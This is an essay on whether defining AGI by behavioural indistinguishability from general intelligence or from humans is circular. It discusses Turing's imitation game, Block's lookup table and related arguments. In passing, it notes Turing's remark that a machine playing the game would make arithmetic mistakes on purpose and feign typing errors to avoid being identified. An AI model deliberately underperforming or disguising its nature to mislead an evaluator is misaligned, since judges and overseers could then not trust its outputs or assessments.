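# Whether behavioural resemblance to general intelligence can define AGI without circularity

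## General intelligence, indistinguishability and the ways a definition can be circular

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with general intelligence, as opposed to a program that does one thing well, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Several large AI companies aim to build it, but people disagree about what general intelligence is. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) start from the lack of an agreed definition of AGI and trace the disagreement to conflicting values. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Some researchers want a machine that works the way a human mind does, while others care only about what it gets done.

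Some people define AGI as whatever behaves in such a way that nobody can tell it apart from general intelligence. This definition is attractive because anyone can observe behaviour, while the inner workings of minds and machines are mostly hidden. But it uses "general intelligence" to define artificial general intelligence, so it may not help a reader who doesn't already know what the term means. Others define AGI as what a large enough model has, which runs into a similar difficulty with "enough". Some kinds of circularity are harmless, so whether the behavioural definition fails depends on which kind it has.

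A definition states what makes something a member of a kind, a criterion is a test for deciding whether a given thing is a member, and evidence makes it more or less likely that it is. Gold is defined as the element whose atoms have 79 protons. A jeweller cannot count protons, so her criterion is how a scratch of the metal reacts to a drop of acid. The ring's colour and weight are evidence, though pyrite has much the same colour. If a forger made an alloy that passed the acid test, jewellers would need a new test, but the definition of gold would stay the same.

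In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008), Anil Gupta and Stephen Mackereth distinguish three grades of adequacy for definitions that aim to fit existing usage. A definition is extensionally adequate if it has no actual counterexamples, intensionally adequate if it has no possible ones, and adequate in sense if it also gives the term the right meaning. "George Washington is the first President of the United States" is only extensionally adequate, because someone else could have been the first president. A criterion can be useful even if it is only extensionally adequate, but a statement of what general intelligence *is* must also hold in merely possible cases. This is why philosophers consider machines that nobody will ever build.

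### Where the defined term comes back

Written out in steps, the short cut looks like this:

1. A machine is an AGI if and only if it has general intelligence.
2. Something has general intelligence if and only if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the behaviour of things that have general intelligence.
3. Two sources of behaviour are indistinguishable if and only if a stated judge, with stated time and means, fails to tell them apart.
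4. To apply step 2, therefore, someone must collect behaviour from things that have general intelligence and set it before the judge beside the machine's.

Whoever does the collecting at step 4 must already know which things are generally intelligent. The choice of judge can also make the definition circular. A judge who calls everything intelligent is useless, so the judge must be competent, and competence here most naturally means being good at recognising general intelligence.

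*On the Definition of Intelligence* (Ng, 2025) gives a more formal definition with the same gap. It defines intelligence as the ability, given examples of a concept, to produce further examples of it. The producer is "ε-intelligent" for that concept if no judge in a chosen family can separate the new examples from the old ones by more than a tolerance ε. The definition is not circular for drawings in the style of the Japanese animation house Studio Ghibli, because the samples are drawings and the judges look at them. The problem arises when the concept is general intelligence itself. Ng concedes that identifying a suitable concept is "itself an act of intelligence", and answers that people settle on concepts pragmatically, keeping those that serve their needs. That may well explain how a community comes by a concept, but it doesn't help someone who has yet to learn which samples are examples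 of general intelligence.

On the traditional account of definitions, which Gupta and Mackereth set out, a definition must let a reader rewrite any sentence containing the new term as a sentence without it, a requirement they call Eliminability. Some definitions that look circular meet this requirement. Mathematicians define powers by two clauses, m⁰ = 1 and mⁿ⁺¹ = mⁿ · m, and the second clause uses powers to explain powers. But 2³ can be rewritten as 2² · 2, then 2¹ · 2 · 2, then 2⁰ · 2 · 2 · 2, and the first clause replaces 2⁰ with 1, which gives 8. Rewriting step 2 in the same way gives "indistinguishable from things indistinguishable from things indistinguishable from…", which never ends because step 2 has no base clause.

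Even a definition that never reaches a base can be of some use. Gupta and Mackereth give the example of a made-up predicate G. Something is G if it is Socrates, or if it is Plato and is G, or if it is Aristotle and is not G. Whatever one supposes at the start, Socrates is G and everyone outside the trio is not. Plato is G only if one supposes he is. The verdict on Aristotle reverses each time the definition is applied. The definition therefore guides use, though it leaves Plato and Aristotle unsettled. It is legitimate on the "revision theory" that Gupta and Mackereth describe, in which a reader starts from a guess about what is G, applies the definition, and sees which verdicts hold steady whatever the guess.

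We can apply the same procedure to step 2. If we start by supposing that the generally intelligent things are human beings, the definition picks out human beings and anything the judge cannot tell from them. If we start with thermostats, it picks out thermostats and good imitations of them. If we suppose that nothing is generally intelligent, it picks out nothing. Every candidate is in Plato's position and none is in Socrates's, because every verdict depends on the opening guess. This dependence is what is wrong with the bare definition, and the fact that a word occurs twice in it matters little.

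### Four cases, and which of them do harm

If a dictionary defines a hill as lower than a mountain, and a mountain as higher than a hill, it defines each term by the other. A reader who has seen neither learns how the two compare but could not identify either. This is the harmful kind of circularity, and such definitions fail even the weaker demand that Gupta and Mackereth call the Use criterion, that a definition should fix how to use the term. The short cut to AGI, as it stands, is circular in the same way.

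Something is red, by contrast, if and only if it would look red to normal viewers in normal light, which Watkins (2012) suggests is slightly overcast daylight. The word "red" occurs on both sides, yet a person can find out whether a thing looks red by looking at it, without already having a list of red things. Philosophers call such concepts response-dependent, meaning that the responses of suitable judges under suitable conditions determine whether the concept applies. Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, holds that this kind of circle need not be vicious, since the formula can show how colour and experience are connected without reducing one to the other.

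However, as Pettit (2005) says in *Response-Dependence Theories*, one must be able to specify the viewing conditions independently, and not as whatever conditions guarantee the right answer. Yates illustrates what happens otherwise with the claim that a thing is square if and only if it looks square to people who can identify shapes accurately by sight, in conditions good for judging shape. This is true but uninformative, and the same formula works for any property. "A system is generally intelligent if judges who are good at spotting general intelligence would say so" is uninformative in the same way.

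The judges could be specified independently, for example as adults who read English, have ten years of schooling and have had an hour of typed conversation with the system. The formula then has content, but it also looks like something that could turn out false. Yates, following the philosopher Crispin Wright, uses this as a test of whether judgements detect a property or determine it. Good judgements about squares reflect a shape that the thing had anyway, while it is at least plausible that good judgements about red determine what counts as red. If general intelligence were like red and every judge became more gullible overnight, a chatbot that fooled nobody yesterday would become generally intelligent without changing. Most people would sooner conclude that the judges had got worse. One can reply, as some philosophers do about red, that the judges who count are the actual ones we have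 today. This blocks the overnight change, but it doesn't explain why today's judges have the authority, and the obvious explanation is that they are good at detecting something that is there anyway.

A further circularity arises when judges must have the property they are judging. Yates discusses a theory on which a creature has a belief if and only if suitable interpreters would attribute that belief to it. The interpreters need beliefs of their own to do this, so the theory presupposes the kind of fact it was meant to explain. Yates calls this a deeper circularity, one that lies in the facts as well as in the wording. Intelligence seems to be in the same position as belief, because a judge of intelligence has to be intelligent. The problem does not arise for colour, since a judge of red need not be red.

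"General intelligence is what humans have" defines the term by pointing, which philosophers call ostensive definition. People teach a child the word "dog" this way, and Gupta and Mackereth give the example of decreeing that one foot is the present length of a particular rod. Such definitions are not circular, and they can even introduce a term that no earlier words could replace. But they can be ambiguous. "The insect on that branch" picks out an insect only if the speaker's experience presents a single one, and humans have many things, including grammar, long childhoods and an ability to cope with jobs they have never seen before. Anyone who points at humans therefore has to add which of these they mean. If they mean the last, that addition is already most of a definition of general capability, the ability to succeed at a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones.

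One useful feature of pointing is that it can pick out a property without defining it. The philosopher Saul Kripke observed that a description can fix what a name refers to without giving the name's meaning. "The man who committed these murders" fixes the reference of "Jack the Ripper", even though that man could have lived without murdering anyone. Similarly, "what humans have" could pick out a property that other things might possess without being at all like humans.

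The remaining case is a circle that people have escaped. Early thermometers agreed at 0 and 100 °C but disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50 °C, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one 26, according to a table in NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lecture notes, named after Hasok Chang's book on the history of the thermometer. To find out which liquid expands evenly with temperature, one has to measure temperature, which requires a thermometer one already trusts.

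Chang answers that nobody had to break the circle in one step. People began with the feeling of hot and cold. They built thermoscopes, which show warmer and cooler without a scale, and accepted them because they agreed with sensation in the clear cases. Then they let the thermoscope overrule sensation in the unclear ones. Numerical scales came later. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. NYU's notes on his closing chapters repeat his joke about a "Bridge Street Bridge", named after a street that was named after the bridge. The name sounds like nonsense but only records how the town grew. The physicist Regnault insisted that instruments be comparable, so that the same situation would not get several incompatible temperatures. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* stresses that for Chang even this gave no final proof, only trained judgement about when the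 agreement was good enough to build on.

This circle is harmless because people can notice when a round goes wrong, for example when two instruments disagree or a prediction fails. Intelligence testing could in principle improve in the same way, but it is also the source of the best-known warning, the psychologist Edwin Boring's 1923 remark that intelligence is what the tests test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who recall the remark, read Boring as worrying mainly that psychologists had dropped most of what people mean by intelligence and kept the part that tests could measure, and less that they check tests against other tests.

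Taken as a definition, Boring's phrase is a form of operationalism, the view that a concept means nothing beyond the operations used to measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* includes the objection that operationalism makes every measuring procedure automatically reliable. If general intelligence is defined as passing before a judge, the judge cannot be mistaken or corrected. If passing is only a criterion for general intelligence, a conflict between the judge's verdict and another test is a discovery, and researchers can ask about the criterion's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability that people say it measures.

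### Indistinguishable to whom?

Indistinguishability is a relation with more places than the word suggests. It holds between two sources of behaviour, for a judge, given an amount of time and a set of tools. Let the judge talk to a source and then say "human" or "machine". Her advantage is

|P(judge says "human" given a human) − P(judge says "human" given the machine)|

where P stands for probability. At 0 her verdicts carry no information about which source she faced, and at 1 they settle it completely. One then calls the machine indistinguishable from a human, for her, if the advantage stays below some small threshold.

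Suppose a town library answers questions by text message, sometimes through a librarian and sometimes through a machine. Each judge in the table has 100 conversations with the librarian and 100 with the machine. All the figures are invented.

| Judge | Time and tools | "Human", given the librarian | "Human", given the machine | Advantage | Verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 5 minutes | 70 of 100 | 66 of 100 | 0.04 | 52% |
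| Specialist | 5 minutes | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.30 | 65% |
| Specialist | 1 hour | 88 of 100 | 28 of 100 | 0.60 | 80% |
| Specialist | 1 hour, with a record of typing speed | 97 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 0.94 | 97% |

The machine is the same in every row. With a threshold of 0.05, it is indistinguishable from the librarian only for the newcomer. The last improvement has nothing to do with the quality of the answers, since it comes from the specialist learning that people type in bursts. The newcomer's 0.04 is also uncertain. With 100 conversations of each kind, chance alone shifts such a figure by about 0.07 either way, so her result is compatible with no advantage and with an advantage of 0.10. Reducing that uncertainty to 0.01 would take about 4,300 conversations of each kind.

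Ng similarly argues that a judge cannot certify that a machine's behaviour is closer to a human's than her own margin of error allows. A judge who answers "human" to everything has an advantage of 0 in telling any machine, or even a brick, from a human. At the other extreme, a judge who is allowed to go and look at what is answering will identify every machine. Between these extremes, whoever chooses the judges largely decides the result.

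Mitropolsky (2026), in *What is Intelligence?*, makes each kind of agent its own judge. An agent of type B learns that it will converse, at even odds, with either another B or an A told to pass for a B. A ranks at least as high as B if B guesses right with probability at most ½ + ε. At even odds the share of correct guesses is ½ plus half the advantage, as the table shows, so Mitropolsky's ε corresponds to an advantage of 2ε. The two measures differ for a judge who is reliably wrong. Her advantage is large, because anyone who knew her habit could reverse her verdicts, but she scores below ½, so A passes. Mitropolsky leaves the right value of ε open and says it may depend on the number of rounds of conversation.

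Small tolerances also add up. If a judge's rate of saying "human" drops by 0.04 from one machine to the next, each neighbouring pair passes as indistinguishable, but after 25 steps the rate has gone from 1 to 0. Mitropolsky wants his ranking to be transitive, so that if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C, but he reports that this is hard to prove. He proves it for a special class of agents in a modified version of the experiment.

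He supports his view with a comparison from computer science, where a stream of numbers is good enough to replace random ones if no judge with limited computing power can tell the two apart. The comparison is fair, but mathematicians can define a truly random sequence of digits without mentioning judges. Each digit is equally likely and independent of the rest, so the standard is fixed before any judging starts. General intelligence has no such independent definition, so people usually use a human being as the standard instead.

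### From "general intelligence" to "a human"

Under the repaired definition, a machine is an AGI if and only if a stated judge, with stated time and tools, cannot tell its behaviour from a human's. Alan Turing's 1950 test compares machine and human in much this way. The definition is no longer verbally circular, because the words "general intelligence" have been removed from its right-hand side. It passes Eliminability, and someone who had never heard of AGI could apply it.

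The definition must also specify which humans the machine is compared with, because newborns and people under anaesthetic are human, and matching them would not show general intelligence. Restricting the comparison to humans with general intelligence reintroduces the term being defined. A tester could reasonably avoid this by restricting it to waking adults who can write, but she presumably chose them over newborns because they show general intelligence. The circularity is then in the grounds for adopting the definition rather than in the definition itself. That is much less serious, and closer to the thermometer makers' position, since a rough idea of clear cases is enough to begin with.

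The larger problem is that the question has changed from whether a machine is generally intelligent to whether it can be told apart from a human. A machine that instantly multiplies two nine-digit numbers is easy to identify, so to pass it must delay its answer or make a mistake. A stiff style also reveals a machine, however good its answers are. Typing errors and a complaint about the weather help a machine pass but add nothing to what it can do. Ng thinks Turing's test is most useful when the machine is at or below the human level. The multiplication example shows why, since above that level more ability makes the machine easier to identify.

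People fail each other's tests as well. Mitropolsky asserts that any two agents are comparable in his ranking, but his definition does not guarantee this. Someone who speaks only Finnish and someone who speaks only Korean could not pass for each other for even a sentence, so neither ranks at least as high as the other. This does not show which of them is more intelligent, because most differences that would stop one speaker from passing for another have nothing to do with intelligence.

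Success is stronger evidence, and Mitropolsky has a good argument for this. If A can imitate B so well that none of the questions B thinks to ask reveals a difference, then A can do whatever B can do, at least as far as B can check. On this view, behavioural resemblance is hard to produce without matching capability. How much can be inferred about A's abilities depends on what the judge asked. An hour of messages about films and holidays tests very little of what a librarian can do. The judge can infer a human correspondent's other abilities from her long experience of other people, most of whom can learn a new job or find their way around a strange town, but she can judge a machine only by that hour of messages.

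## Thought experiments about machines that behave intelligently

The British mathematician Alan Turing introduced the idea of comparing a machine with a human in front of a judge who sees only text. His paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) starts from a party game he calls the imitation game. A man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before.

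The standard is therefore relative. If interrogators mistake the man for the woman in 30 games out of 100, a machine does well if it causes about 30 mistakes in 100. Turing gave the figure of 70% as part of a forecast, though people often quote it as his pass mark. He expected that in about fifty years computers with a store of about 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions.

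One of Turing's sample questions asks the player to add 34957 to 70764. The player waits about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing does not comment on the error, but later in the paper he says that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise reveal that it was a machine.

Turing offered the imitation game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", not as a definition of thinking. He considered that question too meaningless to discuss, and he thought a definition based on ordinary usage would lead to something like a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. He asked instead whether some imaginable digital computer would do well in the game. In the same paper, he first described digital computers as machines that can carry out any operation that a person calculating by fixed rules could do,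 but he noted that this might be circular as a definition. He therefore described the machine's parts (a store, a unit that performs the operations, and a control that keeps the instructions in order), but he gave no comparable account of the parts of thinking.

### Three readings of the game

Philosophers disagree about what justified Turing in replacing the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether they can succeed in the imitation game. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists three answers. On the behaviourist reading, thinking is just behaving as if one thinks. On the inductive reading, success in the game is evidence that the machine imitates or duplicates the relevant features of a thinking human's brain. On the response-dependence reading, a machine thinks if people in the game react to it as a thinker. Only the behaviourist reading makes the game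 a behavioural definition of thinking.

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, argues that a behaviourist would have had no reason to design the game as Turing did. The game measures the machine indirectly, by how often the interrogator errs, so a gullible interrogator can spoil the result. Someone interested only in behaviour could have set the machine a list of problems, with no deception and no human rival. Proudfoot also cites a 1952 radio discussion as evidence against the inductive reading. In it, the mathematician Max Newman said that Turing's test did not allow anyone to go behind the scenes and criticise the machine's method, and Turing agreed.

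Proudfoot's main positive evidence is Turing's 1948 report, whose last part is titled "Intelligence as an emotional concept". He wrote that whether people regard something as intelligent depends as much on their own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. He added that someone who can predict everything a machine does will feel little temptation to call it intelligent. The report also describes an early version of the game, in which a weak chess player tries to tell whether his opponent is another weak player or a person following a program written out on paper. Proudfoot takes "emotional" to mean what philosophers now call response-dependent. In her version, a computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in a game open to almost any topic.

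In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022), Proudfoot deliberately writes "if" rather than "if and only if". Turing admitted that an intelligent machine might fail his test, so she treats success only as a sufficient condition, which leaves open what intelligence is. Her formula is circular in its wording, like the one for red, but it is not empty, because one can find average interrogators without knowing which machines think.

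It is harder to say whether the interrogator's verdict settles that a machine is intelligent or only detects its intelligence. Proudfoot points to features of the game that reduce bias. The interrogator questions a human and a machine side by side, so a habit of seeing minds everywhere should affect both. In early rounds of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots, interrogators were so afraid of embarrassment that they preferred to mistake a human for a machine. These are good reasons to trust a verdict, but they do not show that it settles whether a machine is intelligent. The interrogator is only asked which player is human, so a program that imitates a bored and evasive teenager could be judged human without appearing especially intelligent.

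Other readers give the 1948 remark less weight. Peter Millican takes "emotional" as a warning against prejudice. Shlomo Danziger thinks that what mattered to Turing was whether society would come to see machines as intelligent. Proudfoot replies that Turing dismissed the Gallup poll. In *Has AI Succeeded?*, Rapaport (2026) agrees with Turing that what intelligence really is matters less than whether people take a machine to be intelligent. He adds that there is no single Turing test. A user who chats with a language model and an expert who probes it for weaknesses are running different tests, and researchers' experiments since then have also used different judges and rules.

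Whatever Turing thought, anyone who wants to define general intelligence by human-like behaviour must claim both that everything with general intelligence would pass a test of that behaviour and that nothing without general intelligence would.

### Intelligent beings that would fail

Turing himself gave the simplest case against the claim that everything intelligent would pass his test. A man pretending to be a computer would do very badly because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away, but nobody would conclude that he cannot think. Machines might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does pass. This reply amounts to giving up the claim that an intelligent machine must pass.

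The cognitive scientist Robert French developed the point in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990). He imagines islanders who have never seen anything fly except seagulls. Two of their philosophers decide that a thing can fly if nobody watching a radar screen can tell it from a seagull. Aeroplanes and bats fail this test. Almost nothing except a seagull passes it, and the islanders learn little from it about flight in general.

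French then describes questions that would expose a machine in the same way. People recognise "butter" as a word slightly faster if they have just read "bread", because they have so often encountered the two together. They also have opinions about how well "Flugblogs", a word they have never heard, would do as the name of a breakfast cereal. An interrogator could collect such reaction times and ratings from ordinary people in advance and compare them with each player's answers. The comparison would expose a being that had not grown up among humans, however well it could reason. French concludes that the test detects a human upbringing and the intelligence of a particular culture, rather than intelligence in general.

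French's argument assumes that only a life like ours can produce these associations. This looks less secure now that language models learn from human writing, which preserves many of these associations, so a model that has never lived such a life might rate "Flugblogs" much as people do. But this supports French's view of what his questions measure. A good score would show that the model had absorbed traces of human life, and an alien engineer who had never read a human sentence would still fail. Passing a test before a stated judge is therefore not necessary for general intelligence. A behavioural definition could drop the comparison with humans and require only intelligent behaviour, but it would then need another way to specify which behaviour is intelligent.

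### A machine that looks up its answers

Passing might still be sufficient. The philosopher Ned Block set out to refute this claim in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), and he began by making it as strong as he could.

If intelligence is defined as passing the Turing test, a machine that passes by luck counts as intelligent, and one that fails because of a broken keyboard does not. Block therefore replaces actual behaviour with a disposition to behave, meaning how the machine would answer each possible question. This still excludes intelligent people who are paralysed or have decided to play the fool, because they are not disposed to answer sensibly. Block then replaces the disposition with a capacity, which these people still have. A disposition is specified by rules of the form "if input *i* occurs, output *o* follows". The rules for a capacity have the form "if input *i* occurs and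 the system is in internal state *s*, output *o* follows", where *s* may include working hands and a wish to cooperate.

Judges can also be fooled. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. A user who typed "My father is afraid of everybody" might be asked what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. For Block, an account of intelligence should not depend on how gullible people are, and asking the judges directly whether the machine is intelligent would make the account circular.

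Block removes the judge by supposing, for the sake of argument, that someone can define a "sensible" reply without relying on the idea of intelligence. Under the resulting definition, intelligence is the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses to any sequence of verbal stimuli. Block doubts that anyone can define "sensible" in this way. In a later essay, among the readings for edX's *24.09x Minds and Machines*, he objects that defining intelligence by sensible answers explains one mental notion by a closely related one. In 1981 he grants his opponents a non-circular definition of "sensible" because he thinks that their definition of intelligence fails even so.

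His counterexample is a lookup table, which stores ready-made answers and computes nothing beyond finding the right entry. In one version, the programmers list everything an interrogator could type first and write one sensible reply to each. Under each reply they list everything the interrogator could type next, write a reply to each of those, and continue until the resulting tree covers an hour of typing. During the test, the machine finds the interrogator's sentence on the current branch and prints the reply stored beneath it.

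Suppose the interrogator has only three possible remarks at each turn and the conversation lasts four turns. The programmers must write 3 first replies, 9 second ones, 27 third ones and 81 fourth ones, which makes 120 replies for 81 possible conversations. The full tree for an hour-long conversation in English is enormously larger but still finite, because only a finite number of different conversations can be typed in an hour. To give the replies a consistent character, Block suggests that the programmers write whatever his Aunt Bertha would say.

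The whole conversation so far determines which branch the machine follows, and therefore each reply. If an interrogator invents a card game in the fifth minute and asks for a move in the twentieth, the programmers have foreseen that game and stored a good move, so the machine appears to have learned the rules. It also has answers stored for all the questions that nobody happens to ask, so its success is not accidental and it has the capacity that the definition requires. Yet according to Block it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers.

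If Block is right, even a capacity for intelligent behaviour is too weak to define intelligence, because two systems can respond identically to every possible input while one works out its answers and the other looks them up in a list. Block calls his conclusion psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it. Psychologism rules out at least one way of producing the behaviour and leaves the rest open. Block thinks it would be chauvinism, for example, to call Martians unintelligent because they think by quite different mechanisms from ours. His argument also extends beyond typed conversation to robots. An intelligent being could have eyes that deliver a finite number of black-and-white dot pictures, and programmers could in principle list all the sequences of those pictures, so a robot could also run on a table.

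Block uses the example of Jones to answer the objection that he has merely given "intelligent" a new meaning. Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. People who learn of this stop admiring his chess, and they do not need a new concept to do so, because ordinary judgements of intelligence already allow for misleading behaviour. In a footnote, Block adds that a table produced by cosmic accident, with no clever programmers behind it, would be just as unintelligent, because what goes on inside it would be just as simple. Copying is therefore not the essential fault.

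*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, holds that his argument is unsound and that what matters is the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its processes. One could defend such a view by saying that a machine which plays back recorded sentences asserts nothing, just as an answering machine asserts nothing. But the reason for saying so would presumably be that the sentences are recordings, which is a fact about how the machine produces them. The defence therefore works only if "behaviour" includes more than the words that reach the interrogator.

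Block's argument may also fail to persuade someone who cares only about what a machine gets done. A lookup table that could answer every legal and medical question put to it within an hour would be extremely useful, and it might qualify as AGI on an economic definition. Block uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, so his argument bears on AGI to the extent that "general intelligence" means a property like that rather than the amount of work a machine completes.

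In John Searle's Chinese room, from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book in English. He receives slips of paper with Chinese characters, follows the rules for matching their shapes to other shapes, and sends out slips that read like a native speaker's answers. Searle argues that the man understands no Chinese, and that no computer understands anything merely by running a program, since a computer only follows rules for handling symbols. The rule book could contain any program, however sophisticated, so Searle's argument is broader than Block's, which applies to one crude way of producing the right answers. Block believes that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent. A person can therefore reject Searle's conclusion, for instance by saying that the whole room understands Chinese although the man does not, and still agree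 that a lookup table understands nothing.

### How large the table would be

Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would need too many entries. Block takes from the psychologist George Miller an estimate that there are 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 such sentences, which gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. The programmers write only one reply to each remark, so only the interrogator's 50 sentences create new branches, which reduces the tree to (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ entries.

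Even a much shorter conversation could run in too many ways to store in a table. Suppose the interrogator types 40 words a minute for ten minutes and has only two sensible ways to continue at each word. Those 400 words can run in 2⁴⁰⁰ different ways, which is roughly 10¹²⁰ because 2¹⁰ is roughly 10³. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms by the usual estimate, so a table that stored one conversation on every atom would cover about one conversation in 10⁴⁰. Two continuations per word is also a cautious assumption, since Block's figure of 10¹⁵ sensible 20-word sentences implies between five and six.

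Stuart Shieber uses the table's size to defend the Turing test in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). In an interactive proof, a procedure from computer science, one party convinces another of something by answering unpredictable questions. For example, a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him, and a friend says she can tell them apart. He puts both behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them to her and asks whether he did. If she is bluffing, she has a 1 in 2 chance of being right each time, and a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of being right 20 times in a row. If she does get 20 in a row right, the man can be almost certain that the balls differ, even though he cannot see the difference.

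Shieber treats a conversation as a procedure of this kind. Passing does not logically prove that a machine is intelligent, because the table is logically possible. But assuming the machine fits inside the universe, its chance of getting through a long and unpredictable conversation using only stored replies is negligible. With the figures above, an interrogator who chose at random between the two continuations at every word would stay within the table's stored conversations about once in 10⁴⁰ attempts. Shieber therefore accepts a little uncertainty and restores most of the inference from passing to intelligence that Block had undermined.

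Hector Levesque makes a related argument, aimed mainly at Searle, in *Is It Enough to Get the Behavior Right?* (2009). He replaces Chinese with addition. A man who cannot add sits in a room with a book that lets him give the sum of any twenty ten-digit numbers. If the book listed every problem with its answer, it would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, because twenty ten-digit numbers contain 200 digits and each digit has ten possible values. A book that could exist would have to be far smaller, and might instead explain how to add two digits and carry from column to column. But a man who has learned to follow that book has learned to add. The example shows that a thought experiment can go wrong by leaving the book's contents vague. It does not show that following a compact book for Chinese would amount to understanding Chinese, since nobody knows what such a book would have to contain, but it puts the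 burden of proof on those who say that the book could work without any understanding.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson generalises the point using computational complexity, the study of how the time and storage needed for a task grow with its size. The table makes it trivially true that some program could carry on any conversation of a fixed length, so the important question is whether an efficient program could. Doubling the length of a conversation squares the number of entries in the table, whereas a program that works out its replies may need only somewhat more memory for the longer transcript. The table is therefore a bad way to converse in a precise sense that can be stated without mentioning minds.

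The Substack post *Any Realizable Implementation of a Sufficiently Large Lookup Table Must Be Conscious*, by julianrdcosta, compares Pythia-12b, a fairly small language model, with a table of its outputs. The model handles up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, from a vocabulary of 50,688. It takes up about 40 gigabytes, while a table with its output for every possible input would take about 1.8 × 10⁹⁶⁴¹ bytes. The title's claim about consciousness goes far beyond what these numbers can support, but they do show that a model of this size cannot store a ready-made response to every input. It must produce most of its responses in some other way, which may or may not count as intelligence.

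### Behaviour within a limit on storage

Block anticipated the objection that his machine would be too large to build. He says his opponents had offered an account of what intelligence is, so a counterexample only has to be possible to refute it. In a 1995 passage that Proudfoot quotes, he agreed that the machine is logically possible but not physically possible. This does not affect his 1981 argument. A commenter on the Substack post makes a similar point about Erik Hoel's argument against consciousness in language models, that a substitute does not have to be something anyone could build.

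Proudfoot answers by adding "in the actual world" to the criterion. No such lookup table exists in the actual world, so none can count against it. Turing seems to have thought along similar lines. When Newman observed in 1952 that a machine could in theory find the best chess move by analysing every possible game, but would need thousands of millions of years, Turing replied that time was the real technical difficulty. His 1950 forecast also specified a store of 10⁹ binary digits, which is far too small for such a table. The restriction suits a criterion better than a definition, because if something is intelligent because of how it behaves, anything that behaved the same way in a larger universe would be intelligent too.

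A definition could include the limit explicitly, by saying that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly without an explosive growth in storage or search. The philosopher Daniel Dennett urged Block to accept such an amendment at a conference in 1978. Block replied that it concedes his point, since it places a condition on what happens inside the machine. He is right, but the concession is small. We can measure how much a machine stores without knowing anything about how it thinks, and a limit such as "fewer than 10⁴⁰ binary digits" does not presuppose the idea of intelligence. The amendment therefore adds no circularity. Any circularity that remains is in the notion of a "sensible" response, where Block had agreed to overlook it.

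Block also raises a dilemma for the amendment. If it requires a system to avoid explosive growth altogether, human beings may fail, because our own methods may only postpone the explosion for as long as we need. If postponing is enough, a cleverly reduced table might pass. A fixed storage limit avoids most of this difficulty, because human brains would fall within any generous limit and a complete table for an hour's conversation would far exceed it. Block's further objection is harder to meet. Real people misread questions, get bored and wander off the subject, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people might manage with a modest number of stored branches and some of ELIZA's tricks. A storage limit would not exclude such a hybrid. Only the interrogator can expose it, by asking long and unpredictable questions whose answers depend on one another.

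Shieber's odds have the same weakness. The figure of one in 10⁴⁰ depends on the interrogator choosing freely among the continuations. If interrogators open with the weather and move on to films, programmers can predict their path, and a small table of likely questions would cover many of them. Turing saw the value of less predictable questions. He compares the game to an oral examination, which can reveal whether a student has understood something or learned it "parrot fashion". His imaginary examiner asks a poet why "a winter's day" would not do as well as "a summer's day" in a sonnet, and responds to each answer with an objection that would have been hard to prepare for.

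When a machine of known and limited size passes a long examination of that kind, it is almost certainly not just looking up whole conversations. This is strong evidence that it can suitably answer questions nobody prepared it for, an ability many people would already call intelligence. Block would not always agree. He describes a computer that predicts a person's replies by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body. A body has about 10²⁸ atoms, so this machine would stay within the limit of 10⁴⁰ digits, but Block thinks it would be computing trajectories and not thinking. He admits that he has not fully argued for this, and the intuition is much weaker than the one about the table, because such a complete simulation contains a counterpart of every process in the person's brain, whereas the table contains only sentences.

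No actual machine could be the lookup table, so it is a poor reason to doubt a particular machine. The philosopher Tim Maudlin nevertheless revived it in 2026, in the dispute over whether deployed systems already have general intelligence. The table is still a good reason not to define intelligence by behaviour alone, because anyone who adds a size limit to exclude it has accepted that something besides behaviour matters.

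## Defining general intelligence by the size of a model

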